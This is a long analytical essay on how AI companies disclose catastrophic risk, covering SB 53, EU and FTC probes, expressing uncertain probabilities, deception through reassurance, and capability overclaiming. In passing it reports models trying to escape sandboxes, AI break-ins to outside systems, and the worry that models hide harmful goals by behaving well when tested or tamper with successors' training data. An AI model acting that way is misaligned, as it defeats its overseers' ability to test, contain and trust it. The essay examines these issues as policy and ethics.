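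In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, complained that AI companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The letter doesn't give examples of what the companies left out, though outsiders would find that hard to do. The groups called for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards.

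The European Commission could question the companies directly, and by mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

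The Commission may find that it has no authority over the tests. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the break-ins fall under that exemption. The code of practice applies to a model's whole lifecycle, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not use its powers, the strongest of any regulator, on the incidents that most alarmed people.

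### What each audience can do with the information

Regulators can make better use of technical details than the public can. Their specialists can read the logs and compare reports from several companies to see whether the same failure is occurring at each one. Regulators can also privately warn those at risk. California's legislature kept the reports confidential because it found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

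Members of the public can't do much with a log, but they can vote, campaign, sue or stop using a product. Journalists and independent researchers can compare a company's claims with their own findings. The public can also put pressure on a regulator that isn't doing its job, provided people know what companies have told the regulator.

The main weakness of telling only a regulator is that outsiders can't tell whether an official has studied a frightening report and acted on it or just filed it away. A similar worry prompted ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government was reviewing frontier models. The signatories objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access.

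A sensible rule would be to tell the public everything it needs to judge the danger and the government's response, and to withhold only what would help someone cause harm. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, for example, the company would share the logs, the details of how it escaped and the weaknesses in the safeguards only with the regulator.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found that it matched them only partly or vaguely. It also asked whether a law centered on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* sets out the case for starting with disclosure, which is that it builds up the evidence legislators need for later rules without halting the development of a valuable technology.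 That seems reasonable if the dangers grow slowly, but new models arrive every few months, and a legislature might still be collecting evidence when it needs to act.

Charnock and colleagues make a more modest case for disclosure. They acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. Using the record after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm, but it is still useful after a near miss. METR has also begun to check some of the companies' claims. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks.

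Public disclosure can protect people even if no regulator has the power to act. For example, no official had to order Anthropic's review. But this protection is unreliable because it depends on someone else choosing to respond.

Confidential reports should go to someone who can act on them. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can't order a company to withdraw a model or stop training one. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law doesn't provide for sharing the quarterly summaries of risk from internal deployment. New York's office will at least be able to share both. If Anthropic had not published its August risk report, a few California officials might have read about Model 2 in a quarterly summary, but SB 53 would have given them no power to restrict it.

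## How should a company state a risk it cannot measure?

Legislators in California, New York and Europe now expect AI companies to assess catastrophic risk, but nobody can measure how likely a catastrophe is. A company has test results, which are indirect evidence, and the opinions of its staff. Some senior people have given theirs as percentages.

Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% comes from remarks two years apart. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 he guessed things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. The 25% that Public Citizen's lawsuit quotes dates from September 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). When the interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, Amodei said he hated the term. He put the chance of things going "really, really well" at the remaining 75%, which leaves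 no chance of a merely disappointing future, so he was probably speaking loosely.

Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger was more specific, putting the risk above 10% within a decade but low for current models. He gave this estimate while backing a colleague who had just resigned. According to Gaydio, he was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself.

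### What a 10% risk means

Hubinger's estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction is a degree of belief, whereas Anthropic counted test runs to find that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of them. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* made the same distinction, and added that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero.

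If humanity survives the decade, that won't show that Hubinger was wrong, because he thought survival was more likely than not. People can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain, but nobody can build up a similar record for forecasts of extinction.

If the yearly risk *r* is constant, a 10% risk over ten years means that (1 − *r*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05%. But a constant rate doesn't fit Hubinger's view that the danger lies mostly in future systems. A risk of 0.1% a year for five years, followed by about 2% a year for the next five, also gives a ten-year risk of about 10%. Someone who believed the second version would worry far less about this year and far more about 2035.

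Amodei gave no date for his 25%. Over ten years it would mean about 2.8% a year, and over fifty years about 0.6%, which is lower than Hubinger's average. Readers therefore cannot tell which of them is more worried about the next decade.

### What a speaker has to decide

If a journalist asks a developer's head of safety how dangerous AI is, she could truthfully answer "low" for the models her company runs today or "10%" for the ones she expects by 2035. Anthropic's August risk report covers misalignment risk only from present models, and thezvi wished it had also projected the risk from future ones. Hubinger's post gave both, though most headlines used only one.

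A forecast about future models also depends on what people do. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote in September that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without more robust alignment. He left open how likely humanity was to do that. The two probabilities matter separately because a 10% risk of extinction could mean a 20% chance that someone builds a superintelligence and a 50% chance that, if so, it kills everyone, or a near-certainty that someone builds one and a 10% chance that it kills everyone. A voter who believed the first would have more reason to try to stop anyone from building it.

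The head of safety must also decide whose risk to report. In its February report, Anthropic commits to reporting both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose the whole industry creates a 10% risk, which would fall to 9.5% if one company closed. That company could accurately describe its contribution as half a percentage point, but people who heard only that figure would badly underestimate the danger they were in.

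An employee's own opinion may differ from the company's. In 2025 Hubinger was an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of catastrophe from the misaligned actions of models then deployed. This finding doesn't contradict his post, which was about the next decade. But a corporate report usually contains what all its contributors can accept, which may be much milder than what any of them would say alone. If executives rely on their private estimates when they decide whether to build the next model, the public has good reason to want those estimates too.

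### One company, four opinions

Suppose a company asks four of its experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The average is 15.3%. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 5.5%. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the four probabilities' product, is 2.7%. The company could publish any of these as its estimate without getting the arithmetic wrong.

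The methods also respond differently when one person changes their mind:

| Method | Original answers | If the highest becomes 90% | If the lowest becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15.3% | 25.3% | 15.3% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean | 2.7% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

When experts disagree about a risk, the average of their estimates is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct, but one very high estimate can dominate it. One very low estimate can sharply reduce the geometric mean, and the median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. A company could therefore see the estimates first and then choose the method that gives the most reassuring number. Its choice of experts could also lower the result, since people who think the risk is 50% may refuse to work there.

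Publishing all four answers avoids most of this. It also shows readers that people with access to the same models disagree by a factor of 500, which may be more informative than any of the averages.

### Words instead of numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gives its authors a shared vocabulary for describing uncertain dangers. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Authors rate their confidence on a separate scale, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, so they can call something likely while stating only medium confidence in the finding.

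Anthropic also uses graded words. In February it rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gave no probabilities for either. In April, Anthropic called the misalignment risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the misalignment rating had risen to "low", which Axios linked to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

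Readers can see that the danger grew, but they can't tell whether "very low" meant one in a thousand or one in a million. Verbal ratings also make agreement easy. METR (2026) accepted "very low but not negligible" for the Opus 4.6 model even though it doubted several of the supporting claims, and neither organization had to state the number it had in mind.

The August rating also combined likelihood, severity and uncertainty in one word. In thezvi's summary of the argument, Anthropic's claims implied that the misalignment risk it had analyzed was very low, but the company rated it "low" because it had become less certain. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" with "noticeably less conviction", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger. The IPCC's separate scales would have distinguished the level of risk from the company's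 uncertainty about it. Anthropic also defined misalignment risk as expected harm, so a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths counts as the same risk as a 0.1% chance of a million.

AI companies could not use the IPCC's vocabulary unchanged. On its scale, a 9% chance of human extinction would count as "very unlikely", which is far too mild for a warning. Companies would also need several more grades below 1%, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters a great deal.

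Another weakness of formal scales is that they may leave out whatever nobody can grade. *IPCC and treatment of uncertainties* (2014) describes the criticism that ignoring such information can make an assessment too high or too low. The IPCC's fourth report left rapid ice-sheet melting out of its numerical estimates because scientists understood it poorly, although some suspected it could raise the sea by one to two meters this century. According to Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response*, defenders replied that the report had openly stated the lack of consensus. That is a fair defense against a charge of dishonesty, but people who planned sea walls from the numbers alone would have missed that disclosure.

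Robert Socolow's contribution to the *Climatic Change special issue on uncertainty guidance for the IPCC* (2011) is titled "High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements: tell us more, please". AI companies could take the same advice. In its August report, Anthropic examined eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe and argued that the list was sufficient, but the danger it would find hardest to rate is one that nobody thought to include.

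### Too precise or too vague?

A bare "10%" chance of extinction doesn't show how easily new evidence could change the estimate. A person can give even odds both to a coin they have tossed a thousand times and to a fight between two boxers they have never heard of. One more toss would barely change the first estimate, but a rumor that one boxer is injured would change the second a lot. Estimates of extinction are like the odds on the boxers. Axios observed that inside an AI lab the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

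This is a good reason to explain how shaky a number is, but a weaker reason to withhold it. A company that trains a more powerful model has decided that the risk is acceptable, which it could hardly do without some idea of how large the risk is. If it never estimated the total risk and only checked its safeguards against a list, the public would want to know that too.

A vague statement of risk can be useful. The Center for AI Safety wanted its 2023 statement on extinction to make the worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign, and fewer would have signed if it had included a number. But the public seems to have learned little from it about what the signatories believed. More than three years later, Axios reported that millions of people were alarmed to discover that AI researchers routinely calculate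 the odds of human extinction. The resignation drew much of the attention, so the numbers weren't the only cause, but many people had evidently not understood "risk of extinction" to mean anything like 10%.

A company can address both worries by giving a range and explaining what it represents. "Between 1% and 30%" might mean that one person cannot narrow the estimate, or that staff members are each fairly sure of their own estimates but disagree. More research might help the person, but the staff may first need to find out why they disagree.

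### Could full openness mislead people?

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argued that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. His example was climate science. People who can't check a scientific claim themselves rely on the assumptions that scientists' institutions let through only claims that meet scientific standards, and that such claims deserve belief. John thinks many people judge the institutions by a false picture of science, in which good scientists are always certain and never stubborn, so showing them how research really works may make them reject a well-supported conclusion.

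This seemed to happen in 2009, when someone published climate scientists' private emails. One of the scientists later admitted that they "do not read well", but on closer inspection they showed nothing like fraud. John concludes that experts may sometimes "well-lead" their audience, by leaving out doubts or giving a falsely precise figure so that people end up believing something true. In his example, a shepherd sees one wolf attacking the sheep and shouts that there is a pack, because the villagers would ignore a single wolf. The villagers come because they now believe, correctly, that the sheep are in danger, even though there is no pack.

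Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, replied that well-leading fails if the audience finds out about it, and that it depends on trust the experts may not have. It reminded him of a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Moore also pointed out that people seldom judge experts without help. They rely on journalists, elected representatives and campaigners who have studied the matter more closely and can explain what a strange-looking email means.

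John's own rule is that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", or communicating poorly supported claims for purposes other than the truth. He objects to it because it treats people's beliefs as tools. Figdor (2023) argues in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* that this rule undermines his case, because the shepherd also treats the villagers' beliefs as tools.

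The emails may not support John's conclusion. Barimah (2024), in *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*, noted that the emails were leaked, so the scientists had not been transparent. He argued that if they had explained their methods from the start, there would have been less to distort. Barimah grants that some knowledge, such as how to build an atomic bomb, should stay secret. He also cites studies in which lay people could understand scientific uncertainty if someone explained it well, though the evidence on whether such explanations increase trust is mixed.

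Even if John is right about climate science, his argument does little to help AI companies. Climate scientists had a well-supported conclusion to lead people towards, but frontier developers have no comparable consensus about catastrophic risk, so a company that hides its doubts can't know it is leading anyone to the truth. The company also sells the product, and calling a risk "very low" on weak evidence to protect its sales would break John's own rule. A researcher who privately believed 2% but said 20% to get attention would break it too.

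His warning about raw disclosure is more useful. If a company published four estimates without explanation, some readers might think its experts were incompetent, and others might think the 50% was a measurement.

### What a candid statement includes

The company with the four experts could publish a better forecast by naming an event and a date, such as AI killing at least a billion people by the end of 2036. Estimates of the chance that things go "badly" can't be compared, because people may mean different things by the word. The company would also give separate estimates for the models it runs now and those it expects to run later, and state its assumptions about competitors and the law.

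The company would publish all four answers as personal opinions and explain the disagreement. Perhaps the expert who answered 50% thinks models are already hiding their intentions, and the one who answered 0.1% doubts they will ever be able to. If management relied on a single figure when it approved the next model, the company would publish that figure too, and how it was calculated. It could use words such as "low" if it had defined them numerically beforehand and rated its confidence separately. It would also list the dangers it could not rate, so that readers didn't mistake their absence for a sign of safety.

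The experts could also make forecasts that can be checked soon, such as the chance that one of the company's models breaks into an outside system within a year. If these forecasts were badly wrong, readers would have a reason to trust the experts less, though accurate forecasts wouldn't prove them right about extinction. The company would ask the experts the same questions for every report. If the expert who answered 1% moved to 5%, readers would learn of the change and the reason.

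## When does reassurance become deception?

An AI company can reassure people without saying anything false. It can report that its tests found no danger, publish true scores without explaining them, or have an executive speak calmly in public about risks that frighten him in private. Whether any of this is deceptive depends on what the speaker knows and what the audience believes as a result.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

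In *Lying and Deception* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Carson argued that people lie when they say something false that they don't believe, in a setting where they vouch for its truth. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't vouch for his lines, so he isn't lying. Deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief. A half-truth can do this by stressing the facts that favor one conclusion and playing down the rest. A company that ran ten safety tests and advertised only the eight its model passed would be telling a half-truth.

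In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul disputed the common view that misleading is less serious than lying. In her example, a cook wants to kill a guest who has a deadly peanut allergy, so he uses peanut oil in her meal. When she asks about peanuts, he answers truthfully that he didn't put any in. Saul thought it absurd to call this even slightly better than a lie.

Defenders of the distinction between lying and misleading say that a misled listener draws the false conclusion herself and so shares the responsibility. Saul replied that a victim's carelessness doesn't make a mugging any better. She allowed an exception for courtrooms, where lawyers have the job of catching a witness's evasions. But people who read a system card can't cross-examine anyone, so AI companies can't easily claim that exception.

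Silence is harder to judge. Carson thought that withholding information can be deception when the other person clearly expects to be told. His example was a tax adviser who knows of an exemption her client could claim and doesn't mention it. The client concludes that he can't reduce his tax any further, because he is paying her to tell him if he can.

AI companies create such expectations through what they publish. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety practices, described a possible example in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7's scores on one set of biology questions were too high for the test to rule out danger. When it released Claude 4, it used the test again and reported that its models were below the threshold, but didn't repeat the warning. Readers would reasonably expect a company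 to mention that it had stopped trusting a test. But there is no evidence that Anthropic left the warning out on purpose, and on Carson's definition an oversight isn't deception.

### "We found no evidence of danger"

Suppose a company gives a new model 20 chances to sabotage its work, sees no sabotage, and announces that it found no evidence of danger. A model that sabotages 1% of its tasks would still have about an 82% chance (0.99<sup>20</sup>) of passing all 20 trials. The company would need 299 trials to have a 95% chance of catching such a model.

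The announcement is true, but most people would take it to mean that the company had tested thoroughly. If the company knows that 20 trials were too few, it is misleading them. It could avoid this by adding one sentence saying that the test would probably have missed sabotage that occurs in only 1% of trials.

A test can also be weak because of what researchers call poor elicitation, meaning the testers didn't bring out what the model can do. They may have withheld a useful tool or allowed only one attempt. AI Lab Watch described cybersecurity tests on which a Meta model's success rate rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation. Meta had correctly concluded that the model wasn't dangerous, but its tests didn't support that conclusion. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about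 0.72 after allowing several attempts.

Stein-Perlman admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples because outsiders can't see enough to study elicitation systematically. The examples show that a reassuring result can be badly wrong, but not how often that happens.

### True results without their meaning

Stein-Perlman mainly complained that companies published results and conclusions without explaining how the results supported the conclusions. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not crossed its line for helping novices make biological weapons, but didn't explain what results would have shown that it had. To its credit, OpenAI did warn that its models were "on the cusp" of crossing that line.

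In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three companies' reports more systematically. They used STREAM, a standard they had all helped write, which lists what a report should disclose about chemical and biological tests. The reports covered o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed then available. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then settled disagreements with the third. They also let the companies object.

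Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single report came close to that. On its best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. None of the three gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see modest progress over the last version. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The numbers Google DeepMind published were all true, but without the experts' scores, few readers would have guessed that the model performed at an expert's level.

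A broader study, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), found similar gaps. It scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers on how thoroughly they explained their context. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average was 0.86. The reports scored lowest, at 0.15, on how the company had chosen and paid the testers, which a reader would want to know before trusting a favorable result.

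*From Claims to Compliance*, a paper by Mahule at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. It found that 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no adequate support. Of the claims about safety, only 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no adequate support. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers mostly share open models, and 24 reports from HELM, a public comparison of language models. The abstract doesn't name the models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards are a different kind of document, so these percentages don't show how well frontier developers support their claims.

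None of these studies measured honesty. A company may leave out a sample question because it could help an attacker, or a human score because nobody thought to include it. Reed and colleagues suggested that companies could black out the dangerous words in a question and let an independent party check the elicitation and publicly vouch for it.

### What has changed since 2025

The reports these studies examined describe models that are now several generations old. Companies have since begun to explain themselves more fully. Anthropic argues for the conclusions in its risk reports, and METR has published its disagreements with them. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments.

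The reassurances have changed too. In 2025 companies usually argued that a model couldn't do anything very dangerous. That argument is becoming hard to defend, since Anthropic has told investors that its best models could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI has put Astra in its critical category for cybersecurity. Companies now have to argue that their safeguards will hold and that their models won't try to cause harm. Although the reports are better, outsiders will find these claims harder to check than a score on a biology test, because a model could hide harmful goals by behaving well whenever it detects signs of a test.

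### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), to establish deception the FTC must find that a company said, did or left out something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

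The FTC's standard is stricter than Carson's definition, because the agency needn't show that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was actually deceived. An advertiser that makes an objective claim also implies that it has good grounds for it. A company that advertised its model as safe after 20 trials could therefore break the law even if it sincerely believed the claim. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material. It also holds that accurate small print doesn't always correct a false headline, so a caveat on page 150 of a system card might not be enough to correct a misleadingly reassuring announcement.

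The FTC is more lenient about silence. It doesn't treat every omission as deceptive, "even if providing the information would benefit consumers". An omission is deceptive only if the company's words, or the sale itself, gave people a false impression that the company left uncorrected. The FTC can also act against an opinion that the speaker doesn't honestly hold, and it generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact. Phrasing the claim as an opinion would therefore do little to protect an executive who told customers he thought a model was safe while privately believing otherwise.

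But the test protects consumers. The FTC (2016) limited a later policy statement on deception to commercial speech within its authority, and an interview about the fate of humanity may not qualify. A company could also dispute materiality by arguing that the risk wouldn't affect a customer's choice, since canceling a subscription doesn't protect anyone from a global catastrophe. The presumption that safety claims are material makes that argument weak, though perhaps not hopeless.

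The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It became public at the end of September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. It wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

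On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (first reported in Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. A subpoena only gathers evidence, and the FTC has not accused Anthropic of deceiving anyone.

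### California's ban on false statements

According to AGORA's copy of the text, SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban isn't limited to advertising or to statements made to consumers, so it could apply to a system card, a speech or an interview.

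It has gaps. It covers only statements, so a company that says nothing doesn't violate it. It also covers only risk from the developer's own models, so it might not apply to an executive who said that AI in general will probably turn out fine.

The ban also exempts any statement that was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If the company with 20 clean trials believed that its model posed no catastrophic risk, it acted in good faith. Whether its statement was reasonable might depend on whether its engineers had warned that 20 trials were too few. An executive who called the risk from his company's models tiny while privately putting it at 20% would not be exempt, because he did not make the statement in good faith.

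According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators added the exemption late, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some exemption is reasonable, because experts disagree greatly about catastrophic risk and a company shouldn't be fined for an honest estimate that turns out wrong. But the exemption means the attorney general must find out what people inside the company believed. ARI's complaint that SB 53 has no way to verify what companies report is especially relevant here.

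A ban on false statements could also make companies say less. In the discussion below *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one commenter replied that companies already have reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and another answered that they can have more. One participant thought penalizing false statements would do more good than harm if the law also makes companies discuss the risk in detail. This seems right, because a company that has to publish an assessment can't avoid the ban by keeping quiet, although it can still be vague.

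### Afraid in private

Reassurance is hardest to police when it is conveyed through tone. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he alleged that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Axios published his statement and two colleagues' replies in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly within a few years.

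Both replies are good evidence that people at Anthropic are afraid. They are weaker evidence that executives hide their fear, because neither the two men nor Coxon described a particular executive saying one thing to a reporter and another to a colleague. Axios added that the dozens of insiders it had talked to over several months sounded "increasingly spooked", but those insiders were telling journalists so, though not always by name.

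In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this to him at a Senate hearing in May 2023 and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't told the senators what was. After this prompting, Altman said he feared the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", which is much milder than what he had written in 2015.

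Altman's first answer may have been true, but it left a senator's mistake standing in a setting where the senator could expect to be corrected. By Carson's standard, that comes close to deception if Altman did it on purpose. Two weeks later he signed the public statement on extinction, which suggests that he wasn't trying hard to hide his view.

Other leaders have not softened their warnings over time. Dario Amodei's public estimate of the risk rose between 2023 and 2025. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders publicly warned that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. The phrase "concerns have been raised" in Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of softening than anything Amodei has said in an interview.

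### The charge of cowardice

Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, made a broader accusation in late 2023 in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an essay he wrote with Gabe. The essay described people who privately thought a saner world would stop developing human-level AI, and that carrying on meant more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. It said these people endorsed safety frameworks in public instead, because they thought a ban was infeasible and didn't want to seem extreme. It also accused company leaders of privately wishing progress would stop, but keeping quiet because saying so would hurt them in the race.

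Leahy and Gabe called this lying, whatever the motive, because it predictably leads people to believe something false. Strictly, it is misleading rather than lying, since the people they describe avoid saying anything they think is untrue. On Saul's view, that distinction hardly excuses them.

One strong argument against understating a risk is that it makes people who state it candidly sound less credible. Suppose ten executives each put the risk of extinction at 20%, and nine of them tell a legislator only that AI "carries some risks". The tenth says 20% and sounds like a crank, even though all ten agree. The public judges what is acceptable partly by listening to these executives, so the nine help set the limits that they can tell themselves they are only adapting to.

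One commenter on the essay objected that campaigners who want fewer nuclear weapons aren't lying when they don't add that world peace would be even better. Another, who had talked to people working on AI policy, thought many of them campaigned about biological weapons while worrying more about AI taking over. He didn't consider this a lie unless they were asked directly about a takeover and made the risk sound smaller than they believed.

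That is a sensible test for lying, but it is too lenient on the campaigners. A legislator who thinks weapons are the main worry will write a law about weapons, but filtering a model's answers about viruses won't stop it from tampering with its successor's training data.

### Reasons to sound calm

Company leaders have several possible defenses, and some are better than others.

AI companies might say that alarming people would cause panic. Officials often worry about this, but the sociologist Lee Clarke, who reviewed decades of disaster research in 2002, found that people rarely panic even when terrified. Fear of panic is also a better reason for care in a fast emergency, when a stampede could kill people, than in a debate about models companies plan to build next year. People can't vote sensibly on those plans if the companies hide how worried they are.

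Legal caution is a more respectable reason, since plaintiffs have already quoted executives' warnings against them. It can explain why an executive declines to comment, but it can't justify telling people not to worry, because a false reassurance is riskier than silence under the FTC's rules, SB 53 and securities law.

Leaders may also sincerely disagree with their frightened colleagues, or with their own late-night fears. Someone who tells a friend that the future terrifies her and tells a reporter that today's models are fairly safe may mean both, as Hubinger did. One commenter on the Leahy essay gave rough figures that illustrate another kind of disagreement. He put the risk of catastrophe at 35%, and thought that a US pause on building larger models would cut it to 25%, a regulator enforcing good safety frameworks to 5%, and a long international halt to 3%. A person with those views can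 campaign for safety frameworks without hiding anything. This defense applies to much of the behavior that Leahy condemned, but it fails when a leader answers a reporter's question about the future by talking only about today's models.

The last defense is that moderate people keep their influence. A safety researcher who calls for a shutdown may lose access to the executives who decide how much testing a model gets, and ministers may stop inviting a chief executive who talks about extinction at every meeting. This defense has some merit. Nobody has to lead with their worst fear, and advisers can't make anything safer if nobody listens to them.

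But influence gained this way depends on the listener not knowing what the adviser thinks. A minister who later learns that a calm executive privately put the risk at 20% will wonder what else the executive left out, and may stop believing him when he says a model is safe. The executive could keep most of his influence by proposing modest rules and also saying how worried he is. If the minister asks for his honest estimate, he should give it.

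## Does exaggerating what AI can do breach the same duty?

AI companies have reason to make their systems sound powerful as well as safe. Overclaiming means saying that an AI system can do, or will soon be able to do, more than the evidence supports. A company that overclaims isn't lying if it believes what it says, but it still misinforms the people who believe it.

### Four kinds of overclaim

The crudest kind of exaggeration is a false result, such as a test score the model never achieved. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan judged outright fraud to be rare. But a real score can be just as meaningless if the developer trained the model on the test questions, because the model may have memorized the answers.

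Companies more often choose flattering comparisons. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, against 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. But OpenAI had prompted its own model to reason step by step, while the rivals' scores came from tests without that prompting. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead from 1.9 points to 0.4.

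Anthropic had used a different trick two months earlier, when it compared Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's year-old published scores for GPT-4, although OpenAI had since improved GPT-4. Chan found that the newer version beat Opus on more than half of the tests for which he had both scores. He didn't think the comparison misled people much, since his own experience suggested that Opus was slightly better.

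A company can also exaggerate by drawing a broad conclusion from a narrow test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. If a model does arithmetic accurately, its developer can fairly claim that it works as a calculator, but not that it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions. Companies have cited their models' scores on it as proof of "graduate-level reasoning", but answering such questions correctly doesn't prove that broader ability, just as passing a multiple-choice chemistry exam doesn't show that a student can run a laboratory.

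Confident forecasts are the hardest claims to check, because nobody can test them until the date arrives. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five is a very small sample, and prominent forecasts may be less accurate than others.

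### Who is wronged

Investors who believe an overclaim pay too much for shares, and customers buy tools that don't do the job. Workers can lose more. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Ledger counts that forecast as a failure too. A medical student who avoided radiology because of it would have given up a good career for no reason.

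The harm to the public is less visible. If AI companies keep announcing astonishing abilities that turn out to be routine, legislators will learn to discount their announcements, including an accurate one about a model that can help make a weapon. Stanford HAI also warned that officials were already basing decisions about regulation and funding on questionable readings of test scores.

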